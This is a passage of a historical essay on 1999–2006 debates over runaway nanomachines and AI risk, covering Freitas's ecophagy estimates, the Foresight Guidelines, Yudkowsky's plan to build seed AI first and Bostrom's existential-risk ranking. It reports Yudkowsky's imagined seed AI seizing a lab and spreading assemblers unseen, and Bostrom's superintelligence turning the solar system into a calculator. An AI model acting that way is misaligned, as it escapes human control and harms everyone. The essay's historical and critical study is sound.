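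McGinnis also thought the fear of AI rested on a confusion. He argued that humans seek power and put themselves first because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and that a machine with a different origin need not share those drives. He allowed that a will to power might still emerge, especially if developers bred AI systems by making them compete. He considered indifference to human welfare the more likely problem. He thought programmers could manage it by making machines give weight to human values, but he said little about how they would do this.

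McGinnis therefore wanted the American government to support "friendly AI", which he defined as AI that would not decide on its own to harm people. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects the way the National Institutes of Health choose medical research, beginning with a small budget. He preferred grants to a prize because officials could not define friendly AI well enough to say who had won. To pick research that leads to safe AI, however, the panels would face the same difficulty as the scientist under oath in predicting where research leads. McGinnis hoped that the investment would also help with the other technologies on Joy's list, because a friendly AI could help governments judge the dangers of nanotechnology and biotechnology before they arrived.

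## Calculating and preventing runaway nanomachines, 2000 to 2006

Joy's essay made runaway nanomachines a public worry. In April 2000, Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first attempt to estimate how fast they could consume the biosphere and work out what would slow them down. His paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), renamed grey goo "global ecophagy", the eating of the whole living environment. Around the same time, people at the Foresight Institute were drafting rules to stop anyone from building such machines, and by 2004 Drexler was arguing that nobody had a good reason to build them.

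### Growth without limits

Freitas began with the smallest machine he thought could digest every kind of living matter. It would have a simple computer and two molecular arms of a type Drexler designed in 1992. He estimated that it would contain about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10^-18 kg, roughly as much as the smallest cells that can live on their own. The machines would be made mainly of diamond-like carbon, so the supply of carbon would limit their total weight. All living things weigh about 5 × 10^15 kg, and about 23% of that is carbon, enough for about 1.2 × 10^15 kg of machines.

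If every new part goes to work as soon as it is finished, the total mass after time *t* is

*M* = *M*₀ × e^(*t*/τ)

where *M*₀ is the starting mass and τ is the time a machine takes to build its own weight in parts. The mass grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in each interval τ. To grow from one machine to 1.2 × 10^15 kg, the population has to multiply by about 7 × 10^32. The natural logarithm of that number is about 76, so the process takes 76 intervals. The size of the initial release matters less than one might expect. Releasing a whole kilogram of machines, about 6 × 10^17 of them, would only cut the 76 intervals to 35.

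With τ at 1 second, the biosphere would be gone in 76 seconds. Freitas thought this speed was probably unachievable, because the arms would have to move a hundred times faster than in Drexler's design, and the extra heat would cause errors and damage. He considered 100 seconds more reasonable, which gives a total of just over two hours. If each copy had to be complete before it started work, the population would need 109 doublings, or about three hours at 100 seconds each. Even 100 seconds is far faster than the quickest bacteria, which take 15 to 20 minutes to divide and can digest only a few kinds of food.

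### Distance, materials and energy

The machines also have to reach their food. Freitas assumed that they would drift on the wind at about 10 metres a second, so machines released at one place would need about a month to reach the other side of the world. The time falls with the square root of the number of release sites, so a hundred evenly spaced sites would cut it to three days and a million to 40 minutes. Freitas imagined aircraft scattering the machines as they scattered leaflets in wartime. Distance therefore protects against a leak from one laboratory, but it gives little protection against an attacker who plans a release from many sites.

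Scarce elements would also slow the copying. The nanomachine parts designed by then used eight elements, and sulphur made up 4% to 8% of their weight. The human body, which Freitas used as his sample of living matter, is only about 0.2% sulphur. Machines that had to gather sulphur from their surroundings would take 19 to 41 times as long to copy themselves, stretching the two hours to as much as about three and a half days. Engineers who knew this would presumably try to use less sulphur.

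Energy is less of an obstacle, because living matter is fuel as well as raw material. The plants on a square metre of land hold about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight delivers there. Ordinary rock has little carbon and almost no usable energy, which is why Freitas worried about the biosphere rather than the planet's crust. He thought the greatest near-term risk might come from much simpler machines that consumed one uniform, energy-rich material. His example was tyre rubber and road asphalt, because cars and aircraft would carry the machines from one supply to the next.

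### Waste heat

The tightest limit in Freitas's paper is heat. Drexler had estimated that ordinary methods of building with carbon would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product. The Earth can shed extra heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it must get hotter. The faster a designer makes the machines work, therefore, the hotter the planet would become.

Freitas calculated the shortest possible time for the last replication cycle, in which the machines go from half their final mass to all of it:

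*t*(last) = *E* / (*a* × *T*⁴ − *S*)

*E* is the heat released in that cycle, *T* is the average surface temperature in kelvin, *a* × *T*⁴ is the heat the Earth radiates at that temperature (*a* is about 2.8 × 10^7), and *S* is the sunlight it absorbs, about 1.75 × 10^17 watts. With no extra heat, this simple model gives a temperature of 281 K, or 8°C. These are some of his results, converted from seconds:

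| Average surface temperature | Last cycle at 100 MJ/kg | Last cycle at 10 MJ/kg | Last cycle at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 19 months | 8 weeks | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100°C, water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

The oceans could in principle absorb all this heat with hardly any change in temperature, but the machines would be on leaves and wood, surrounded by air, which conducts heat badly. Freitas calculated that if the heat from burning the whole biosphere stayed in the machines and their food, they would warm by about 5,000 degrees.

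His best-known result is that ecophagy slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which he thought was near the point where climatologists would notice immediately, would take about 20 months "to run to completion". This matches the top left entry in the table, 5 × 10^7 seconds, but that entry covers only the last doubling. Once the machines reach the heat limit, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the last takes *t*, the earlier ones take *t*/2, *t*/4 and so on, and the total is about 2*t*, as Freitas says later in the paper. By his method, then, the whole heat-limited phase at 4°C of warming would take a little over three years.

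He did include the doubling in another example, where the average temperature rises to 27°C. Machines with a τ of 100 seconds would reach the heat limit when they weighed 5 × 10^10 kg, or 0.001% of the biomass. According to the formula for unlimited growth, this would happen less than two hours after release. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. The 20 months and the seven months therefore measure different things, although they look comparable.

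Another inconsistency makes the process look slower than it should. The times in the table correspond to 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter on Earth, but Freitas had already calculated that carbon would limit the machines to 23% of that weight. The process could be several times faster, unless breaking down the discarded matter gives off just as much heat.

The time to completion also exaggerates how much warning people would get. A limit on heat limits how fast the machines can build, so once they reach it, their total mass grows linearly. In the seven-month example, they would consume 1% of the biosphere about two days after reaching the limit, and half of it in under four months.

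### Satellites, nets and Finney's objections

Freitas concluded that fast machines would be hot enough to detect and slow ones would leave time to respond. Machines slow enough to avoid heat detection would need many years to consume the world's biomass, and plants would partly grow back in the meantime. He estimated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of that biomass every year to outpace regrowth.

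He then considered machines that would multiply elsewhere before attacking living things. Some might feed on methane on the seabed, where he thought existing instruments could detect their heat before they had used a billionth of the available carbon. Others might live on rock and sunlight and would need at least 2.6 years to match the weight of the biosphere. Airborne machines would be harder to stop. Freitas calculated that solar-powered dust made from the elements in air could block out the sun within two days, and that it would take only three and a half hours to go from 1% dimming to complete darkness. More sensitive dust monitors might give an earlier warning. As a defence, he proposed non-replicating robots carrying a fine net over the entire planet, which would take about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. The net would therefore arrive after the sun was blocked out, although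 by then the machines would be shading one another and growing much more slowly.

Besides the moratorium on foraging replicators, he recommended continuous infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's surface to find unexplained hot spots, and eventually direct sampling of land, sea and air. He also wanted a long-term research programme on defences, including ways for defensive machines to tell friend from foe.

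Finney (2000), a programmer on the Extropians' email list, posted a detailed reply, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, on 13 May. He welcomed hard numbers in a debate that had mostly dealt in generalities, but did not think they supported the conclusion. He argued that the 20-month case makes sense only for machines designed to consume the whole biosphere unnoticed, and that people would notice the loss of New York whatever the global temperature. An attacker would therefore have little reason to limit the warming to four degrees.

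Finney also thought 100 MJ/kg was far too pessimistic about the machines' efficiency. Drexler had meant the figure for systems in which saving energy was not a main goal, but it would matter a great deal to the designer of a stealthy weapon. Plants already use only about 38 MJ to fix each kilogram of carbon. At 10 MJ/kg, the seven months would fall to about three weeks. Finney added that at 0.1 MJ/kg, which Drexler considered possible in theory, everything would be over in minutes. That is an overstatement, since Freitas's figures give several hours at 27°C, and even completing the last cycle in 17 minutes would require heating the planet almost to boiling point. But Freitas defended the higher figure mainly by arguing that early designs would be inefficient, so his reassurance applied only to those designs.

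The strongest objection concerned what would happen after detection. Freitas's plan for protecting plants and animals called for about 10^21 robots, enough to enter and inspect each of their cells about once a year. Finney observed that this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet the attacking machines in the same paper could not match the efficiency of a green plant. Freitas had said that defenders would need technology "of comparable sophistication", but the defence he described was much more sophisticated than the attackers. If the first dangerous replicators arrive while nanotechnology is still crude, a crude defence will have to stop them, and the paper doesn't describe one. Finney suspected that the Foresight Institute had made a political decision to play down grey goo and that the paper was consistent with that decision.

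### Containment rules from biology

Freitas's satellites could help only after someone had released a replicator. Nanotechnologists looked to biology for ways to keep one from surviving outside the laboratory, because scientists there had been writing containment rules since the 1970s. Early in that decade, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, a regulatory overview, the experiments raised concern partly because most of the people doing them were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a voluntary pause in some of the work. An international conference met the following February at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether the pause should end.

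Scientists at the Asilomar conference decided that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead behind suitable barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles: scientists should plan containment as part of the experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

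The statement described four levels of physical containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks in rooms kept at low pressure, showered on leaving, and incinerated or filtered the air from their safety cabinets. Berg and colleagues expected biological barriers to contribute more to safety than physical ones. Researchers would use bacteria that could not survive in nature, and would insert the new DNA using viruses or loops of DNA that could grow only in specified hosts. A bacterium that escaped on someone's sleeve would then die. The participants thought such organisms could make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude", but insisted on rigorous tests before anyone relied on them.

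The participants at Asilomar agreed to defer experiments that no existing containment could make safe, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and of genes for toxins. They expected to start with strict rules and revise them as they learned more. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued similar guidelines and gradually relaxed them. The Foresight Institute was impressed that privately funded laboratories voluntarily kept submitting their plans for review.

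### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a workshop in Monterey, a few miles from Asilomar, to draft similar rules for molecular nanotechnology. The twelve participants included Drexler, Merkle and Glenn Reynolds. They were still debating whether the draft was ready to publish widely when Joy's essay appeared. The Foresight Institute invited Joy to a session on the draft in May 2000, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to comply. The first public version came out on 14 June in an announcement that Ling (2000) forwarded to an email list under the title *Foresight Institute publishes guidelines for development of nanotechnology*.

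The guidelines' central rule, which Kurzweil had cited, was not to build anything that could replicate in a natural environment. The guidelines proposed several ways to enforce it. Engineers could make a machine depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, much as the Asilomar scientists had wanted bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. They could use Merkle's broadcast architecture, which makes copying depend on an outside signal. They could also program machines to stop working on a set date.

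Other rules were meant to stop replicators from evolving by ruling out the inheritable copying errors that von Neumann had wanted. The guidelines called for encrypting any complete set of instructions that a replicator carried, so that a copying error would scramble the whole set. The offspring would then not work, and natural selection would have nothing to act on. Freitas and Merkle report that Freeman Dyson found encryption the most interesting idea in the document and wondered whether living cells had evolved something similar against viruses. Dyson also thought the guidelines might be a bit too cautious, but that people could relax them later, as biologists had done with theirs.

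These safeguards are well suited to preventing accidents. A machine that needs a synthetic vitamin, an outside signal and an uncorrupted blueprint would have to overcome all three restrictions to replicate out of control, and without evolution it could not do so gradually. But the comparison with Asilomar is weak in one respect, because the biologists could already do the experiments they were regulating and could test whether a disabled bacterium died outside the laboratory, while nobody could build a vitamin-dependent nanomachine to test. People also disputed whether anyone ever would, most famously Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley.

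The guidelines were also voluntary. Zyvex, the first company to support them, employed Freitas and Merkle, who had both helped write them. The Foresight Institute did not endorse a treaty because, like More and Kurzweil, it expected even a 99.99% effective ban to leave the work to whoever ignored it. The objection applies equally to a voluntary code, since people who would evade a treaty would not make their devices depend on a vitamin because a professional body recommended it.

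### Factories without free-living replicators

Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler went further in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in 2004. They argued that useful molecular manufacturing doesn't need small free-living replicators, so a safety rule against them would barely restrict it.

The alternative was a factory, which Drexler had outlined in 1992 and Freitas and Merkle describe. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and the first machines sort and orient them. Other machines join the molecules into small pieces, and progressively larger machines join these into larger ones. The process has ten stages and takes about an hour to produce an object that weighs about a kilogram and is roughly 20 centimetres across. The molecular machines stay in fixed positions, and each does one job. Jacobstein (2006),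 in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, says that a machine taken out of such a factory would not work, like a light bulb taken out of its socket.

Production can still grow exponentially because a factory can make another factory. If each made a copy of itself every hour, one factory would become 1,024 after ten hours. Unlike grey goo, each new factory needs people to supply it with purified chemicals, power and instructions, and it cannot move around to find them. Early writers on nanotechnology had assumed that cheap production required assemblers that multiplied like bacteria, but Phoenix and Drexler showed that factories could multiply without being able to operate independently.

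Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology on what a grey goo machine would need. It would have to move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry its complete blueprints and a computer to read them, break down whatever chemicals it found, and use the results to build copies of itself. The tiny fabricators in a factory have only the last of these abilities. Combining all five in one microscopic device would take a great deal of difficult engineering, and the center concluded that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of producing grey goo by accident.

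"Absolutely" is too strong. The conclusion is convincing for a company building the kind of factory Phoenix and Drexler described, but it doesn't cover someone who deliberately makes artificial life that can survive outdoors and then loses control of it. That would still be an accident, even though the project was deliberate and unusual. Freitas had mentioned this possibility in 2000, when he wrote that experimenters might evolve such machines on purpose.

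### From accident to misuse

By 2004 Drexler regretted having made accidental grey goo so easy to imagine. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004), he still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology in 1986 without the risks, but he wished he had chosen a less catchy name and suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He also wished he had started earlier to describe molecular manufacturing in terms of desktop factories, so that people would picture a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet instead of a swarm of nanobugs. He called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" and said the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology in a world of economic and military competition.

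His suggested name also reflects how the problem had changed. Once engineers had a simpler and safer way to manufacture things, the only people with a reason to build a free-living replicator were those who wanted the replicator itself. Design safeguards don't stop them, because a malicious builder will leave out the vitamin, the broadcast signal and the expiry date, however careful everyone else is.

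Freitas accepted that free-living replicators might be unnecessary and inefficient but said people might build them anyway. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought they would have almost no military or commercial value, though they could be useful for blackmail, and it worried about irresponsible hobbyists. It cited the large number of computer viruses as evidence that some people find the challenge of releasing a replicator irresistible. Freitas added a story from the journalist Clive Thompson, who in 2004 visited Mario, an Austrian programmer who had put a tool online that generated malicious software for anyone. Thompson named his program, selected an option to erase a hard drive, and received a finished three-kilobyte file.

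The story matters because Mario's visitors did not need his skill. A nanomachine is much harder to produce than a file, but Phoenix and Drexler's factories would reduce the difference. If people had general-purpose molecular factories on their desks, one expert could design a dangerous replicator and others could make it from the instructions. The factories would remove the danger of an accident, but they could also help people cause harm deliberately unless their makers restricted what they would build. Jacobstein, revising the Foresight Guidelines in 2006, recognised that the main risk was what such factories produced. He thought that sophisticated terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, engineer replicators able to spread in the wild.

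Freitas had already considered attackers in his 2000 paper. He expected them to work in two phases, first letting their machines multiply as quietly as possible, then having them stop copying and start destroying. The first phase matters because the damage depends on how many machines there are. He estimated that about 40 grams of suitable machines inside a human body could kill in one second, while one milligram would need about 60 years. Defenders who find the machines early therefore have a huge advantage. Their job is also easier during the multiplying phase, since wrecking a complex machine takes less effort than building one. Once the destruction starts, only preparation is still fully effective, so defenders must already have their own machines in place.

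This brought the discussion back to Drexler's active shield, and to Joy's objection that a shield could attack what it was supposed to protect. Jacobstein recommended research on an artificial "immune system" and conceded that skilled attackers could turn it against itself, as happens in autoimmune disease. He answered that natural immune systems are useful despite this flaw, and that engineers could add redundant layers of security and keep improving them. That may be enough for a body, which can survive many small failures and belongs to a species with billions of other members, but a planetary shield would have only one biosphere to protect.

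Phoenix and Drexler thought weapons that do not replicate deserved more attention. As Freitas quotes them, such weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment, so dangerous nanotechnology should be dealt with through arms control. A government with molecular factories could make them in enormous numbers and would have good reason to avoid any weapon that might spread back across its own borders. Joy had grouped nanotechnology with genetics and robotics because its products could copy themselves, but by 2004 Drexler, who had proposed the technology, thought its main danger came from non-replicating products.

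## The plan to build AI before nanotechnology, 1999 to 2002

In January 1999, five years before Drexler called grey goo a distraction, Eliezer Yudkowsky already feared nanotechnology more as a weapon than as an accident. That month, aged 19, he sent *Major Technologies* to the Extropians' email list. He predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. Researchers at Zyvex or the Foresight Institute would naively publish what they knew, and somebody would reduce the Earth to grey goo. Another subscriber, Billy Brown, replied that the people at Foresight had thought carefully about how to prevent this. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: Major Technologies* that their active shields were "a pipe dream". He thought a shield might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but he was sure it would lose to "red goo", meaning replicators built for war.

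Yudkowsky compared nanotechnology with nuclear weapons. He argued that mutual deterrence would fail because nanotechnology would be more destructive, a country could develop it with less visible preparation, and whoever struck first would gain more. Countries with nuclear weapons might even attack a rival that was close to building a working nanoweapon, so the war could begin before anyone had one. He concluded that humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI", meaning building a superhuman AI before any of this could happen.

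### The forecasts of March 1999

Two months later Yudkowsky gave the mailing list some dates and a probability, which another subscriber quoted in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He thought humanity had no more than a 30% chance of "making it", and probably less. He expected the AI to be a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, using each improvement to find the next.

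| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| War fought with nanotechnology | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| Seed AI becomes superhuman | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human becomes superhuman | 2025 | 2040 |

On these dates, war would come three years before AI if both arrived as early as possible, and at least five years before it if both arrived when Yudkowsky realistically expected them. AI would come first only if its builders did about as well as they possibly could while nanotechnology took its expected time, which was the outcome he wanted to bring about.

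The subscriber who quoted Yudkowsky, writing as den Otter, thought AI was the greater danger. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", while a superhuman mind, which the list called a Power, would have everyone at its mercy. Den Otter wanted to escape to Mars and delay the singularity by almost any means until he could become a Power himself. Yudkowsky replied that if only one person could ever become a Power, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and den Otter's chance of winning would be one in six billion. He would rather face a Power than "ravenous goo", because only the Power might turn out to be benevolent.

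This is a reasonable answer if those are the only two choices. Yudkowsky thought they were, because he put the chance of a future with neither at practically zero. But den Otter's objection to AI does not depend on Mars, and Yudkowsky said little in reply about why a Power would be kind. In the post den Otter was answering, Yudkowsky had asked whether anyone could be so certain that morality was subjective, and that AI-based Powers would kill them, that they would deliberately avoid an AI-based singularity. If there are moral truths, a very intelligent machine might discover and act on them without anyone giving it good goals beforehand. In a December 2004 post to another mailing list, he said he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

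One reader of the discussion told the participants that they were "as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists", according to a later message in the thread.

In October 1999 Xiaoguang Li, another subscriber, summarized Yudkowsky's reasoning step by step, and Yudkowsky agreed with the summary in *Re: >H: The next 100 months*. He reasoned that destruction is easier than construction, so war with nanotechnology was virtually certain. A Power that began as a human being would be no more trustworthy than a designed one, and would take longer to create. A designed Power should therefore come before the war, because it would at least make the outcome uncertain. Li then objected that humanity would almost certainly be insignificant to such a mind. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know, and put the probability between 10% and 60%. He could have meant the chance that people would survive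 or the chance that they wouldn't matter, but on either reading he accepted at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

In *>H: The next 100 months* (1999), he gave an hour-by-hour account of the outcome he hoped for. A seed AI starts up on 8 January 2008, using spare computing power from around the world. At nine in the morning it begins to rewrite itself. At ten it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in a basement and uses the equipment to make an assembler. By eleven the assembler has quietly reproduced throughout the Earth's atmosphere, and the singularity follows at two in the afternoon, before anyone has time to panic.

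At eleven o'clock, self-replicating machines spread through the air without permission, which is physically the same event that Freitas would soon be calculating how to detect. Yudkowsky counted it as a rescue because of who controlled the machines. In this scenario the AI gets the dangerous technology and uses it before anyone else can, rather than preventing it from arriving, so the outcome depends on the AI's goals.

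### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced a full programme for winning the race. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) estimated when each technology would arrive if work on it continued at the current rate and no other new technology intervened. It gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by about 2010, and predicted AI in 2020 and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, in 2040. For nanotechnology, Yudkowsky had started from a prediction of 2015 that *Wired* attributed to Drexler in 1995, then moved the date earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He admitted that he had not explained where most of his figures came from.

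These dates left a ten-year gap. Yudkowsky thought AI could close it, since money and programmers could speed up the work fairly easily, but that uploading had no hope of doing so. He set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and stressed that this was a deadline and not a forecast. Slower progress all round would be welcome, but nobody could count on it.

He planned to begin with an open-source AI framework. Volunteers would write it, as they had written Linux, and companies would use it to find bugs and cut the cost of software. An industry would grow up around it and improve it for profit, and a nonprofit institute would pay for the final seed AI. He thought the work could start with about $100,000 and continue for three years on $300,000. If new laws got in the way, the project might move to Australia or even China.

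Yudkowsky also planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would come first. He thought people should design survival stations in space beforehand, so that some humans would survive a war. He considered the most effective precaution to be having a crude seed AI ready to run on the extremely fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible, where brute force might make up for a poor design. He also suggested a time capsule of AI research that could survive a nuclear war, so that AI would have a better chance of arriving before nanotechnology the second time.

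The plan covers AI thoroughly but gives surprisingly little detail about the danger from nanotechnology, which it was meant to pre-empt. Yudkowsky wrote that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos". He could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what people could do with it at each stage, or how long the software would take. Yet he predicted that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened, and he argued from this that people were in no position to be picky about which kind of singularity they got. He treated a nanotechnological disaster as nearly certain, though he couldn't describe how it would unfold, and used that to justify accepting a danger from AI that he had put at 10% or more.

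### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The purpose of the institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, was to build the seed AI. The founders soon dropped the idea of an open-source industry, and Yudkowsky added a note to his plan saying that much of it was obsolete. A better understanding of seed AI had convinced him that a small private team might be able to build one in three stages.

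In October 2000 the institute gave its best guess on its website that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It also said that an AI it designed would be friendly to humanity, and that the institute would not exist if its founders didn't believe this. Safety was therefore one of its aims from early on, but it treated safety as a feature of the AI it was hurrying to build.

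The institute was trying to build AI before nanotechnology, but it had close ties to nanotechnologists. Yudkowsky had rushed out a technical paper in time for a Foresight Institute gathering in May 2000, the same month Joy discussed the draft nanotechnology guidelines there. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* passed on the new charity's announcement and called Yudkowsky a Senior Associate, Foresight's term for a supporting member. The announcement listed seed AI, the singularity, and "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals designed to be benevolent. The institute also wanted to persuade other AI projects to adopt Friendly AI.

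*Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001), a *Wired* report, brought Friendly AI to a wider audience in April 2001. It covered the 21-year-old Yudkowsky and *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), a long essay he had spent eight months writing. Most of the essay concerns how to design an AI's goals, but in a chapter on policy Yudkowsky explains why AI's builders should hurry. He argued that AI differs from other powerful technologies because people can give it a conscience, so a Friendly AI working in nanotechnology would enthusiastically design defences and refuse to design weapons. He also believed that AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but considered this "logically beside the point". The deciding factor for him was that success with AI would do more to reduce the danger of nanotechnology than success with nanotechnology would do to reduce the danger of AI.

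Yudkowsky rejected Joy's call for relinquishment, saying that Joy kept writing about what "we" must give up when humanity was nowhere near that united. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he argued, "we" could more easily end world hunger. He expected computers to keep improving during a partial ban, putting AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement".

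He thought relinquishment appealed to people because they treated all existential risks as equally unacceptable. Someone with this attitude might turn down a 20% risk in favor of a 5% chance of escaping all risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, even though the total risk would then be about 86% (0.95 × 0.9). He used similar figures against Joy on 30 April 2001 in an exchange with Eugene Leitl, a subscriber who agreed with Joy and asked only that people "hold the horses until we're ready".

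The arithmetic is right, but Yudkowsky chose the figures. He assumed that a failed attempt at relinquishment would more than quadruple the danger by driving the work underground, which Joy's supporters would dispute. Leitl was also asking for a delay, not for a world without risk. Yudkowsky replied that he had explained in detail why slowing down would increase the danger, and that anyone who wanted to slow down should explain in equal detail why it would reduce the danger.

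He reasoned that faster computers make AI easier to build but no easier to build safely. While computing power is scarce, only brilliant researchers can create an AI, and they are the people most likely to understand Friendliness. As computing power becomes plentiful, less able people can build one, and eventually somebody might do so by accident. He expected the safety work to take less than a tenth as many programming hours as the rest of the AI, so a careful project would not fall far behind a careless one.

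This argument leaves out what researchers could learn during a delay. Yudkowsky assumed that inventing a theory of Friendliness would take the same intelligence whatever computers were available, but it could also take years of work, and starting on AI later would give people more time. He did foresee that his estimate of the hours could be wrong if developers had enormous computing power and could evolve an AI instead of designing it. Friendliness would then be harder and could take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped it would finish ahead of the others. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, "but not a hundred". Today's developers train their systems with huge amounts of computing power and do not write the goals in by hand, which is much closer to evolving an AI than to the design he was hurrying to build.

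Yudkowsky also opposed regulation, and used the Foresight Guidelines to explain why. The guidelines required nanomachines to encrypt their blueprints, a feature of the device that an inspector can check fairly easily. He did not think anyone could write a law that a court could check as objectively and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI, because Friendliness depended on whether the programmers had understood what they were doing. He preferred "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that should come first and speeding it up. Even a few people could begin this immediately, without the political power that a ban needs.

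### Bostrom's list of disasters

Nick Bostrom was meanwhile working on a more general account of the same dangers. He presented an early version at the Foresight Institute's Senior Associates gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), he thanked Freitas and Brian Atkins for their comments and Joy for discussions, so the paper came directly from the group that had been arguing about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

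Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that, if it went badly, would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A civilisation that permanently stopped developing would meet this definition even if nobody died, so relinquishing technology for good could itself be an existential disaster. The definition therefore ruled out applying Joy's remedy too widely, but not a temporary halt.

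He called sudden extinctions "bangs" and ranked eleven kinds, from most to least probable:

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear war
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which people are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered pathogen
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology, or grey goo
7. Something unforeseen
8. A disaster caused by a physics experiment
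9. Naturally occurring disease
10. An asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

Bostrom offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and gave no probability for any single item. He thought it would be a mistake to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he called this a subjective opinion, and the figure covered slower disasters as well as bangs. The ranking is best read as a record of what a careful person in this group worried about in 2001.

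Joy's three technologies account for four of the top six places in Bostrom's ranking, but Bostrom did not group them by self-replication. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first because a destructive replicator seemed much easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, and building one would not require rare isotopes or large factories. Even if the defence came first, states might still race to build nanoweapons and have strong reasons to strike first. He ranked nanotechnology accidents five places lower because engineers could prevent them with the safeguards described in the Foresight Guidelines. He warned, however, that military pressure might keep engineers from using those safeguards, just as nuclear technology could have been purely peaceful but had produced arsenals on hair-trigger alert.

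For pathogens, Bostrom could cite a recent experiment. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and they had published the work openly. Genetics was the only one of Joy's three fields in which Bostrom could point to a dangerous new replicator that somebody had already made.

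As an example of the risk from superintelligence, Bostrom imagined someone asking a machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns the whole solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He described the mistake as raising a subgoal to a supergoal. People want a calculation done because it helps with something else they care about, and they would stop if it began to kill people. A machine whose highest goal is the calculation has no such reason to stop, and it could calculate more if it had more matter.

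This would superficially resemble grey goo, since machinery consumes everything and everyone dies. But the calculator spreads because expansion serves its goal, whereas grey goo wants and understands nothing and spreads because each machine copies itself. The calculator might build with self-replicating machines, as Yudkowsky's imagined AI did with its assembler, but it could equally use ordinary factories that never copied themselves.

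The difference matters for prevention. A replicator that depends on an artificial vitamin dies when it can't find any, but a superintelligent machine that needed the vitamin would work out how to make it. Encrypting a blueprint stops copying errors from producing dangerous descendants, but it wouldn't help with the calculator, which does what its makers told it to do. The safeguards against grey goo restrict what a machine can do, and they work because the machine isn't trying to get round them, so making the calculator safe requires giving it a different goal.

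### Which technology should come first

Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that bans would not be enough. He argued that if a technology has large commercial potential and requires no rare materials, somebody will probably develop it, and that a single breach of a ban on destructive replicators could be fatal. He proposed differential technological development, so that protective technologies would arrive before dangerous ones. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors while delaying work on weapons. In nanotechnology, it would mean having defences in place before many independent powers could attack.

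Bostrom was prepared to support drastic measures to ensure that AI came before nanotechnology. If a laboratory had just built an assembler, and dangerous replicators were much easier to make than a defence, he thought all countries should accept limits on assemblers and thorough monitoring. Under his proposal, a country that refused would face pressure and ultimately a pre-emptive attack, even if it had not started any violence. Max More had accused Joy of wanting a ban nobody could enforce. Bostrom addressed enforcement directly, and his solution shows how much force a reliable pause might require.

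He thought superintelligence especially worth promoting because it could reduce so many other risks. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology so much that the dangerous period between the first replicators and adequate defences would be shorter. It had dangers of its own, but these were ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". His argument and Yudkowsky's share four premises:

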